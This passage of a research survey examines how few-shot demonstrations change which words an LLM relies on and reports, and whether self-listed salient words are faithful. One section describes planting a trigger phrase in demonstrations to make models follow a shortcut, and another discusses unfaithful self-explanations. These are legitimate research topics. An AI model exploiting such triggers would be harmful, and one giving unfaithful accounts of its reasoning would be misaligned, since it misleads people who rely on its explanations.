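| AGNews, corrected | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.9% | 84.3% |
| TREC, uncorrected | 47.4% | 57.7% | 60.2% | 45.6% |
| TREC, corrected | 57.4% | 75.7% | 69.7% | 66.9% |

On AGNews, the correction alone raised zero-shot accuracy by 30 points, nearly as much as eight examples did. The model could therefore already do much of what the examples seemed to teach once the bias was gone. Examples can also add their own bias. On TREC, uncorrected accuracy was lower with eight examples than with none, and the correction raised it by 21 points.

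Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones. This barely lowered accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, across 12 models that included GPT-3. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. If the same is true of salience, demonstrations with random labels should change a model's salient words about as much as correctly labelled ones, which would be easy to test.

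Newer models still have such biases. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models can favour a class because of the length of its label. A label such as "not offensive" takes more tokens than "offensive", and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The paper's correction adjusts for length before it subtracts the remaining bias.

What this means for salience depends on how a researcher measures it. With two labels, the log-odds s(x) are the logarithm of the first label's probability divided by the second's. The correction subtracts a constant c, which depends on the prompt but not on the query text. The salience of word w on this scale is then

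[s(x) − c] − [s(x without w) − c] = s(x) − s(x without w)

Correcting a constant bias doesn't change any word's score when scores are differences in log-odds, because the bias cancels, but it can change them when scores are differences in probability. Suppose the log-odds of "negative" for a review are 5 with the word "dull" and 3 without it, and that bias adds 4 to both. Removing "dull" lowers the probability of "negative" by about 0.04 before the correction and 0.46 after it.

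| | With "dull" | Without "dull" | Salience of "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, biased | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Log-odds, corrected | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Probability, biased | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.04 |
| Probability, corrected | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.46 |

Measured in probabilities, "dull" seems eleven times as important after the correction, although its effect on the log-odds is the same. If we instead count how often the label changes, "dull" has no effect before the correction and a decisive one after it. So when a model gives every text the same label, words have little or no salience by either measure, but they may still affect the log-odds.

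*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests that the effect of the words often survives. Diffusion language models fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With eight demonstrations, some of them collapse to a single label. The paper tested several corrections on 45 such cases. Content-free queries such as "N/A" and random words from the task's own texts each repaired only 16. Setting c to the average log-odds of the test texts restored a normal balance of labels in all 45 and accuracy in 36, or 25 by a stricter standard. This correction can restore accuracy only if the log-odds still separate positive texts from negative ones. In most of the collapsed cases, then, the texts still affected the model's scores, but not enough to change the label.

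The effect of examples is harder to predict when the model lists the words itself. A model biased toward one label can still list words that seem to support that label. Examples that remove the bias would change the label for some texts, and the list would have to change with it. Lists should therefore change mostly for the texts whose labels change. A study can't test this if it reports only average agreement between the lists from before and after examples were added.

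### Carrying information through the label words

A language model processes its input in layers. In each layer, attention lets the vector for a token take in information from earlier tokens, so by the later layers a word's vector can contain information about much of the text before it. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) traced how information from the demonstrations reaches the point where the model produces its answer. They studied GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on four tasks covering sentiment, emotion, news topics and question types.

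They gave each link between two tokens a salience score by multiplying the attention weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight:

I = | Σ A ⊙ ∂L/∂A |, summed over the attention heads in a layer

A is the table of attention weights, L is the error, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The formula applies Input×Gradient to links instead of words. In the early layers, links from a demonstration's text to its label word, such as "Positive", scored high. In the later layers, the strongest links ran from the label words to the position where the model answers.

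Wang and colleagues then blocked some of these links. Stopping the label words from receiving information in the first five layers changed the model's answers a great deal. Doing the same in the last five layers, or blocking randomly chosen words that were not labels, had almost no effect. In a third test, they kept only the stored vectors of the label words and dropped the rest of the demonstrations. The model ran 1.8 times as fast and lost little accuracy, so the demonstrations' other words were mostly unnecessary by that stage.

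*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a task vector as a summary of a task, such as finding an antonym, taken from inside a model as it processes a few-shot prompt. Adding the vector to the model's internal values during a zero-shot run can make it perform the same task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations.

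A single vector does not seem to be enough for every task. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, compared two tasks on LLaMA-7B. When the task was to name a country's capital, one demonstration raised accuracy from 0 to 70%, and a task vector copied into a run without real demonstrations worked about as well as the demonstrations. The other task was to output 1 for strings of six or more characters and 0 for shorter ones. No single example defines that rule, and the model needed more than seven examples to exceed 80% accuracy. On this task, the copied task vector left accuracy close to chance.

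Zheng and colleagues had more success when they copied the vector at each demonstration's answer into a prompt whose answers were random. In one version of the string task, accuracy was 0.78 with real demonstrations, 0.66 with these separate vectors and 0.61 with the best single vector. But the single vector did slightly better, at 0.62 against 0.60, when the task was to tell digits below 5 from the rest. The separate vectors also seem to hold something more general than the strings they came from, since removing the information about string length from the middle layers hardly lowered accuracy.

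These findings don't show which words of the query will be salient, but they suggest a way to test whether demonstrations change that. A researcher could insert the task vectors into a zero-shot run, where the prompt has no marked words to copy, and measure the salience of the query's words. If it shifted as it does with real demonstrations, the cause would be information about the task. The annotators' conventions take several examples to show, so they are probably more like the string-length rule than like naming capitals, and a single task vector might fail where separate ones succeed. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report how the query's own words scored.

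### Settling which feature decides the label

A handful of examples usually fits more than one rule. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts that fitted two rules equally well. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or topic. They then used test texts for which the two rules give different labels. For example, a positive restaurant review should get 1 under the sentiment rule and 0 under the topic rule. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and each test used 1,200 texts.

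This mechanism can explain how the same label comes to have different salient words. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, describe a model's prediction as an average over the rules that might apply, weighted by how strongly the demonstrations D support each one:

p(y | x, D) ≈ Σ q(h | D) · p(y | x, h), summed over the possible rules h

They present this as an abstraction, not a full account of the mechanism. If the weights q depend only on the demonstrations, a word's occlusion score is the average of its scores under each rule, weighted by q. Take the review "The film was wonderful" and suppose both rules give label 1 a probability of 0.9. Under the sentiment rule, deleting "wonderful" lowers this to 0.5 and deleting "film" leaves it unchanged. Under the topic rule, the effects are reversed.

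| | 90% sentiment, 10% topic | 20% sentiment, 80% topic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Salience of "wonderful" | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Salience of "film" | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Changing the demonstrations could move the weights from the first column to the second. The label and its probability would stay the same, but the most important word would change. Label-only demonstrations could do this if they fitted one rule better than the other.

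Si and colleagues tested how easily a prompt can steer GPT-3 from one feature to another. They used the original davinci model and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Without steering, both relied much more on sentiment than on alternatives such as topic, length or punctuation. The table shows how often the models followed the alternative feature, averaged over sentiment, toxicity, question answering and inference between sentences.

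| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 0 and 1 only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature's values | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| An instruction to use the feature | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| An explanation in every demonstration | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the examples fit only the alternative | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The explanations followed a template, for example "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." Of the prompts in these experiments, they are the most similar to cue-marked demonstrations, and for text-davinci-002 they worked better than examples that ruled out the other feature. They also changed the model's labels, which copying the format of a list would not do. Cue-marked demonstrations may therefore change measured salience as well as the list, at least when the labels alone don't show which feature decides the answer. However, the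 explanation comes before the label, so the model can name a feature first and then choose a label to match.

Some features were much easier to switch to than others. With sentence pairs from MultiNLI, explanations made text-davinci-002 follow the source of the text (government documents or fiction) 76% of the time, up from 29%. For word overlap between the two sentences, the rate rose only from 39% to 42%. No method reliably overcame a strong preference, so demonstrations that point to an unusual cue may have little effect on the label.

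Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, added a trigger, either an ordinary word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to demonstrations with one label and then to test texts with a different label. A model that relied on the meaning of the text would ignore the trigger. On film reviews from SST-2, the accuracy of OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 96% to 75% with the word and to 62% with the sentence. Adding the trigger only to the demonstrations, or only to the test texts, made little difference, so the drop came from the link between trigger and label that the demonstrations had set up. One demonstration with the trigger, out of eight, was enough to create that link.

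Tang and colleagues also measured salience by masking words and recording how the model's performance changed. The trigger words scored high. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of demonstrations affects which words influence the model, though the scores are for words in the demonstrations and not in the query text. If the trigger has the same importance in the query text, a faithful list would have to include it, and cue agreement would fall because no annotator would mark it.

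Demonstrations can mislead a model even when they are correctly labelled. Qiu and colleagues reversed the sentiment of reviews and changed the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". When they edited all 32 demonstrations, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary SST-2 reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing the demonstrations with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" did much less harm, so the drop was not simply due to a lack of useful demonstrations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the model learns reversal as part of the rule and applies it to reviews with similar wording. If so, phrases that the edited examples share with a query should gain salience, but the study did not test this.

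The two studies found different effects of model size. In 2023, Tang and colleagues found that larger models generally relied more on the planted trigger, although not in every dataset. In the 2026 experiment, larger models were more robust, and edited examples hardly affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models. The manipulations may explain part of the difference, since a planted word predicts the label perfectly in the demonstrations, while a negated review only shows an unusual way of expressing an opinion. But for a task as familiar as sentiment, examples may no longer have much effect on which features the largest models use.

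### Evidence that examples change little

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to tell which of eight emotions a short scene conveyed. Each scene suggested an emotion without naming it, for example by describing a table set for two beside a photo and a small urn. The prompt normally contained two worked examples with explicit emotion words. For one model, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Keeman also ran the test without the examples.

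The probe's score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.934 with the examples and 0.938 without. Its score for telling emotional scenes from neutral ones was 1.000 both times, which left no room for improvement. The examples added nothing measurable to what the model encoded about the emotion, which counts against the idea that a model needs examples to extract the relevant features from a text. The examples could still affect the answer, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use when it answers. They could change how much each part of that information counts towards the label without changing the information itself.

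The toxicity study by Casanova and colleagues found that prompting often fails to correct wrong labels. The conference abstract of *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* reports that added information in the prompt corrected 36.4% of zero-shot errors, while the full paper gives 34.8%. Both figures combine several kinds of prompt, not just those with examples. In a smaller test on irony and subjectivity, few-shot prompts corrected 45.0% of errors. Errors the model made with high stated confidence were the hardest to correct. In the toxicity study, prompts corrected 20.8% of errors made with confidence above 90%, compared with 51.8% of those made with confidence between 60% and 70%.

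On toxicity, four examples raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 81.5%, but many labels can change even when accuracy barely does. Giving the models the dataset's definition raised accuracy to 82.0% and changed 11.3% of the labels. Since there are two possible labels, the definition corrected about 6.5% of the labels and made about 4.8% wrong. The explanation would have to change for at least the texts whose labels changed, even though accuracy rose by less than 2 points. The low correction rate does limit how much the second mechanism can explain. If most errors came from a simple bias towards one label, the added information should have corrected more of them.

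In de Langis and Kang's 2022 test of GPT-3, adding important words to the prompt had little effect on accuracy. The words came from human annotators, readers' eye movements or scores computed by other models. The words identified from eye movements often differed from those the annotators marked. In "Thank you for your kind comment", for example, annotators marked "thank you", while readers spent longer on "your kind comment".

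| Source of the important words | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.0% | 90.4% | 95.2% |
| Human annotators | 94.0% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 94.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 96.4% |
| Time spent looking at each word | 94.0% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 96.4% |

These percentages correspond to about 83 test texts, so zero-shot accuracy with no marked words and with human-marked words differs by a single text. Accuracy was already 95%, so marked words could improve it only slightly. The result also fits the first mechanism, which need not change any labels.

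Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ran a larger comparison using explanations written in full sentences. They put six examples in each prompt, chosen from texts the model had mislabelled when given no examples, and varied who wrote the explanations. They scored only the answers. The table gives average accuracy for GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B on four of the six tasks.

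| Prompt | e-SNLI | Commonsense questions | Sarcasm | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.593 | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.516 |
| No examples, step-by-step reasoning | 0.591 | 0.756 | 0.752 | 0.806 |
| Examples with labels only | 0.724 | 0.791 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| Explanations by the model itself | 0.711 | 0.753 | 0.556 | 0.877 |
| Explanations by people | 0.726 | 0.773 | – | – |
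| Explanations by GPT-4o mini | 0.701 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.900 |
| Explanations by o3-mini | 0.608 | 0.780 | 0.814 | 0.916 |

On e-SNLI, label-only examples raised accuracy by 0.13, and adding human explanations made almost no further difference. Adding explanations written by o3-mini removed most of the gain. Explanations helped much more with sarcasm and Boolean expressions, but step-by-step reasoning without any examples also helped a lot on those tasks, so much of the benefit may come from the model writing out its reasoning before it answers.

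The content of the explanations still mattered on e-SNLI. Adding a correct human explanation to the label made little difference, but when Dhaini and colleagues shuffled the explanations, so that each example had one written for a different pair of sentences, accuracy was 0.106 lower than with a matched set. Shuffling had no effect on the commonsense questions.

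## How salience varies with the choice of examples and wording

A comparison of zero-shot and few-shot salience often uses only one prompt of each kind. However, a model's salient words can change while the query text stays the same for several reasons, including chance differences between runs, the wording of the request, the choice and order of the demonstrations, and a change of model. A difference between zero-shot and few-shot salience is therefore weak evidence that the examples had an effect unless it is larger than the differences that occur without adding examples.

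### Estimating the background variation

A researcher can estimate each source of variation by changing one thing, holding the rest fixed and comparing the resulting lists of salient words. The figures in this table are invented. Each is the average Jaccard overlap between two lists for the same text.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same zero-shot prompt, run twice | 0.70 |
| Same few-shot prompt, run twice | 0.72 |
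| Same few-shot prompt, demonstrations reordered | 0.64 |
| Zero-shot prompt, request reworded | 0.61 |
| Two few-shot prompts with different demonstrations | 0.55 |
| Zero-shot prompt and few-shot prompt | 0.52 |

Lists from two few-shot prompts with different demonstrations overlap by only 0.55, so a zero-shot list differs from a few-shot list about as much as two few-shot lists differ from each other. The difference in the last row may therefore come from the particular demonstrations used rather than from adding examples in general. Running one few-shot prompt 100 times would not settle this, because every run has the same demonstrations. More test texts would not help either, because a quirk of the demonstrations can affect all 300 texts, while chance differences between runs tend to average out. Claims about few-shot prompts in general, including claims about differences in cue agreement,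 need several sets of demonstrations.

For full rankings, Kendall's W measures the agreement among any number of runs. If *m* runs each rank *n* words, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that word i received, then

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

where R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 when all the runs agree and 0 when every word has the same sum. Suppose three runs rank four words from the pair about the children:

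| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ten" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| "Five" | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| "children" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| "playing" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average sum is 7.5 and the squared differences add up to 35, so W = 420/540 = 0.78. Random rankings give an average W of 1/*m*, which is 0.33 for three runs and 0.01 for 100. A W of 0.4 is therefore close to chance with three runs but far above it with 100.

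*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows why the effect of wording should be compared with the variation between data samples, although it studies circuits (the internal connections a model uses for a task), not words. When the researchers reworded an instruction for Qwen2.5-7B on sentence pairs, the old and new circuits overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits traced from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65–70%, and random ones by less than 5%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than a different sample of data would. Without the comparison between halves, the 25% difference after rewording could easily be mistaken for an effect of wording.

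### Instability that comes from naming

Two lists can also differ because the model gave the same feature two names. *Necessary or Sufficient?* measured how much this matters before its main experiment, which tests whether the features a model cites affect its decisions. In one task, models matched a client to one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, they rated the risk of a prompt sent to a chatbot. In both tasks, they also had to name the three features that had influenced them most.

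The researchers compared 13 prompts asking for these features. Twelve let the model use its own words and differed in numbering, tone and output format. The thirteenth listed the permitted names, either the 18 fields of the client's profile or eight categories of risk. To isolate the effect of the names, they compared this prompt with one that was otherwise matched but let the model choose its own wording. Positional instability is the share of the three positions whose text changes when the model receives the same input again.

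| | Free wording | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommendation | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Prompt risk | 0.858 | 0.240 |

With free wording, nearly all of the positions changed, but much of this instability was probably paraphrase, such as "net worth" in one run and "total wealth" in the next. Using fixed names removed about 75% of the instability in the advisor task and 72% in the other task. The free-wording result alone would make the explanations seem arbitrary, since a model that picked client fields at random would score 0.944.

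Part of the reduction may come from the fixed list limiting what the model can cite, rather than from naming. With free wording, the model might combine income and assets into one reason or mention something that is not a field. Sorting the free answers into the 18 fields and measuring the instability again could separate the two effects. The remaining instability of 0.24 may also overstate the problem, because swapping the first two features changes two of the three positions even though the model cites the same three features.

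A model that lists words from the query text has less room to paraphrase, but an exact comparison still counts "ten" and "ten children" as different answers. Demonstrations with marked cues can make the model more consistent in choosing between such forms, so few-shot lists may look more stable than zero-shot lists even if the model picks out the same evidence. Researchers can avoid this by numbering the words of the query text in both prompts and asking for the numbers.

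### Importance rankings over many runs

A ranking can be unstable even when the names are fixed. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) studied which facts about a person help a model predict that person's survey answers. They gave six models a target question and another question from the same survey, and asked them to score from 0 to 100 how important the other question was to the prediction. Repeating this for every question in the survey produced a ranking. They did this for 20 target questions in each of four surveys, with 100 runs per model, or 30 for the two largest.

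The rankings agreed only weakly. Mean W was between 0.25 and 0.5, well above chance but far from 1, the value for identical rankings. Each score came from a separate prompt about a single question, so neither naming nor list order can explain the differences.

Agreement generally rose with model size among the Llama models, but among the Qwen models the largest had the lowest mean agreement. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, almost reproduced its ranking for some target questions but varied widely for others.

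Like Kendall's tau, W counts changes among unimportant items as much as changes at the top, so it may understate how consistent the rankings are for practical purposes. Fröhling and colleagues also had the models choose the five most important questions from the full list. The table shows how often the most frequently chosen question was among the five.

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
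| Llama (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) | 14.8% | 21.6% | 57.3% |
| Qwen (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters) | 15.1% | 32.4% | about a third |

Larger models were more consistent here, although the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was no more consistent than the 7-billion one. Even the most consistent model left out the question it chose most often in more than 40% of runs. The researchers shuffled the list between runs, so these figures reflect both chance and the order of the options.

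These models ranked survey questions in general, not the words behind a particular answer, and all the prompts were zero-shot. A short text has fewer words to rank, so its ranking may be steadier. Still, the study shows that a single ranking can be very unreliable. Averaging improves reliability. If single rankings correlate at 0.25, two averages of ten rankings each should correlate at about 0.77.

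### Rewording the request

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added a single token to the end of ten prompts and compared the lists of important tokens before and after. The Jaccard overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the lists were equally long, an overlap of 0.45 means that about 38% of the tokens were replaced. Rerunning the unchanged prompts would show how much of this difference the added token caused.

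Larger changes in wording can change the size of the scores while barely changing the ratio between those for the query text and those for the rest of the prompt. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, computed gradient norms for the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-JT. One prompt asked a plain question about the text. Another attributed the text to someone called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, the average score of a token in the query text fell from 3.10 with the first prompt to 1.68 with the second (in thousandths). The average for the surrounding prompt tokens fell from 12.79 to 6.71, so the ratio between the two only moved from 0.24 to 0.25. The lower score for the query text therefore need not mean that the text mattered half as much. The ratio also changed by less than 0.03 on the other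 four datasets. These averages do not show whether the ranking of words within the query text changed.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and measured the logit, the raw score a model gives to a possible next token. The template explained more of the variation in the logit than the question did in every model except two small GPT-2 models.

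Salience need not vary just as much with the template. If a template adds the same amount to the logit for every question, that amount cancels in occlusion, as a constant label bias does. A word's score changes only if the template alters how the model responds to that word, and the comparison of templates with questions does not show how often that happens.

Liu and Chu also measured how far different kinds of rewording moved the model's internal vectors. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved them most, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. A stability test that uses only careful paraphrases may therefore miss the changes that affect a model most.

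In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) measured salience under few-shot prompts. They gave GPT-J eight demonstrations, either with answers only or with a short explanation before each answer. They marked the relevant words in each question themselves and computed gradient scores for those words. When they reworded arithmetic questions, the scores changed greatly with answer-only demonstrations but stayed nearly constant with explanations. When they ran the same question 20 times with random sampling, the scores again varied less with explanations.

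Part of that stability may arise because smaller scores vary less in absolute terms. Explanations also lowered the scores of the relevant words on all four datasets, which the researchers attribute to the longer prompt. Scores of 10, 12 and 14 spread over 4 points, while scores of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 spread over only 0.4, although the proportions are identical. Dividing the spread by the average would show whether any difference in stability remains. Sampling also changed some of the answers, and the gradient for one answer need not match the gradient for another.

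### Choosing and ordering the demonstrations

Most research on the choice and order of demonstrations has measured accuracy. In *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried all 24 orders of four labelled examples, along with prompts that used only some of the four. LLaMA-65B averaged 63.6% accuracy at sorting questions by type, with a standard deviation of 14.2 points, and 76.8% at sorting news by topic, with a standard deviation of 5.0. Accuracy still varied with the arrangement after correcting for label bias. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, averaged 66.8% on question types after the correction, but only 57.2% with the worst arrangement.

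Later studies mostly measured smaller effects. *Order Matters* (2025) tested models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5-nano. The average spread in accuracy was 0.0197 when only the order changed and 0.0225 when the examples changed, so order mattered almost as much as selection. Accuracy varied less in larger models. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), reordering the demonstrations produced a standard deviation of about 11% of the model's average error score. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that order had little effect on classification with many demonstrations but still mattered in reasoning tasks whose demonstrations include worked solutions.

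Word salience can change with the order of the examples even when accuracy does not. A model can label 90% of the texts correctly under each of two orders but be wrong about different texts. Even when every label is the same, the model may rely on different words. Conversely, an order that only biases the model toward one label can lower accuracy without changing any word's effect on the log-odds.

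Teofili and colleagues address the question more directly. They compared self-reported scores from three models on ten datasets of paired records, using a zero-shot prompt, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, and a few-shot prompt with ten solved pairs. They conclude that such explanations are often unstable. However, comparing these three prompts cannot show how the scores would change with ten different examples or a different order.

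None of these experiments keeps the query text and instructions fixed, changes only the order or choice of demonstrations, and measures how the salience of the query's words changes. A small experiment of this kind would need perhaps five sets of demonstrations, four orders of each set and five runs of each order, or 100 runs per text. Comparing runs within an order, orders within a set, and sets with each other would show how much salience varies with repeated runs, the order of demonstrations and the choice of demonstrations. These separate estimates are needed for a comparison with zero-shot prompts.

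### Different models, and words that carry the same signal

Changing the model can also change the list. In the advisor task of *Necessary or Sufficient?*, the features cited by four settings of GPT-5.4 that differed only in how much they reasoned had an average overlap of 0.827. The average across all pairs of the eight models tested was 0.676. Six of those 28 pairs are between GPT-5.4 settings, so the other pairs must average about 0.63. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, because models that recommend different advisors should give different reasons.

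Training the same kind of model twice can also change a ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this is unavoidable when features are collinear, meaning that they are correlated and carry overlapping information. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher salience score in that model.
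- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

Suppose "dull" and "boring" always appear together in a collection of film reviews. A classifier can rely on either word and be equally accurate. It scores "dull" higher when trained from one random starting point and "boring" higher when trained from another. A complete ranking has to put one of the words first, say "dull". A stable ranking has to keep "dull" first for both classifiers, which makes it unfaithful to the second. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. The argument requires only two models that score the words in opposite orders, and Caraker and colleagues argue that ordinary training will produce such models when the features are interchangeable.

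Correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable. In a breast-cancer dataset, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places 48% of the time across 50 trained models. In a set of loan records, a person's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. For interchangeable features, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many trained models and reporting a tie.

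The theorem is about retraining, and changing the prompt does not retrain the model. The same argument applies if we treat each prompt as producing a separate model, and "dull" scores higher than "boring" with one set of demonstrations but lower with another. Experiments are needed to determine whether changing the demonstrations reverses the scores in this way. The theorem does not justify a word ranking that changes when the same prompt is repeated, because a single model with a single prompt can have a ranking that is faithful, stable and complete.

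The paper's evidence from transformers, the type of network behind language models, comes from DistilBERT, a small text classifier. The researchers fine-tuned it five times on film reviews and ranked words by attention. For 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs, including "not" and "bad", the order changed in more than 10% of comparisons. With five models, any disagreement exceeds that threshold. Caraker and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, not a formal extension of the theorem. Neighbouring words also match the theorem's conditions imperfectly, since "not" and "bad" together produce a meaning that neither has alone.

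A single prompt can also contain redundant text, for example when a demonstration repeats a sentence from the query. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that some salience methods divide the credit between copies, so each copy looks less important than the original did. The paper's method, RISE, largely avoids this when parts of a prompt are duplicated, paraphrased or reordered. RISE's rankings are sometimes slightly less stable than those of the older methods, so choosing a method by rank stability alone could favour one that handles repeated text badly.

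The simplest remedy for a list of salient words is to group near-synonyms with similar scores. If one run lists "dull" and the next lists "boring", this counts as a complete change in an exact comparison, but a reader learns much the same thing from both.

### When salience should change

Whether a change in salience is a fault depends on what changed in the prompt. If a model receives the same prompt twice and gives the same label but lists different words, neither the text nor the task can explain the difference. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that variation between runs undermines the common assumption in faithfulness tests that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

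Rewording a request without changing its meaning, or reordering the examples, should not change which words matter. If a model's own list of the words that mattered changes anyway, measured salience can help show whether the model itself is unstable or only its self-report is.

New demonstrations are different because they can redefine the task. Suppose a model has to decide whether "You are an idiot" is toxic. If the demonstrations label only attacks on race or religion as toxic, "idiot" should contribute little to a toxic label. If they label any personal insult as toxic, "idiot" should be the most important word. A model that gave "idiot" the same salience score under both sets would be stable, but it would have failed to pick up the definition of toxicity in the demonstrations.

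Researchers can use this difference by preparing several sets of demonstrations for each of the two definitions. Salience should be more similar between sets that teach the same definition than between sets that teach different ones. If overlap is 0.70 within a definition and 0.40 between definitions, salience depends on the task. If it is 0.45 in both cases, the changes in salience come from incidental features of the examples or from chance.

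## Whether closer agreement makes a truer explanation

When examples bring a model's list closer to the annotated cues, it is tempting to conclude that the list has also become a truer account of the model. The reasoning goes like this:

1. With examples in the prompt, the model lists more of the words that people marked.
2. People marked the real evidence for the label.
3. The model gave the right label, so it used the real evidence.
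4. The few-shot list therefore shows what the model used.

The first step is a measurement, and it holds for some models and tasks but not others. The second is mostly right, but annotators marked words that justify a label to a reader, and these may not be the words that led them to choose it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for their choices even when experimenters had secretly switched the outcomes. The difference hardly matters for "Five" and "ten", since anyone can check that the numbers conflict. It matters more for politeness, where Hummingbird's annotators agreed much less on the words than on the label.

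The third step is the weakest, because a model can be right for reasons that no annotator would mark. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes a classifier that should recognise how an argument is built but relies on the vocabulary of particular topics. The models that label SNLI pairs from the hypothesis alone are a clearer case. They are right about two times in three, but a list of words containing "Five" would be a false explanation for all of them, because "Five" is in the premise, which they never received.

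Even if a model uses the evidence, its list of salient words may have improved only because it copied the pattern in demonstrations with marked cues. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) used no worked examples in its prompts. Such examples would have to show explanations known to be true of the model, and people cannot supply those.

Agreement can still be informative. If a model's labels do depend on the words annotators mark, a word list that moves closer to theirs becomes a truer explanation, even if the model only copied a pattern. Researchers can test whether the labels depend on those words.

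### Deleting the listed words

The usual test deletes the listed words from the query text, runs the same prompt again and checks whether the label changes. The share of texts whose label changes is the flip rate. Deleting any words may change some labels, so the flip rate means little until we compare it with the rate from deleting the same number of random words.

If the model returns probabilities, two finer measures are available. With *f* for the probability of the original label, x for the full text and r for the listed words, they are

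comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the review "This slow and dull film wastes a fine cast on weak jokes", and lists "dull", "slow" and "wastes" as the most important words. The other probabilities here are also invented.

| Words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The three listed words | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 | 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03 |
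| Three random words, on average | 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04 | 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 |

A good list scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. The second score is confusing because a low value means that the listed words are enough to reproduce the output. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* points out that researchers use sufficiency to rank methods, and that a high or low score has no clear meaning by itself.

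Researchers often mask words instead of deleting them. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) replaces the unlisted words in a post with asterisks and blurs the unimportant parts of its image. The same measures work for words that people chose. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025), the researchers assumed that experts' marks on cancer reports were plausible, but still measured whether a model could reproduce its prediction from the marked text.

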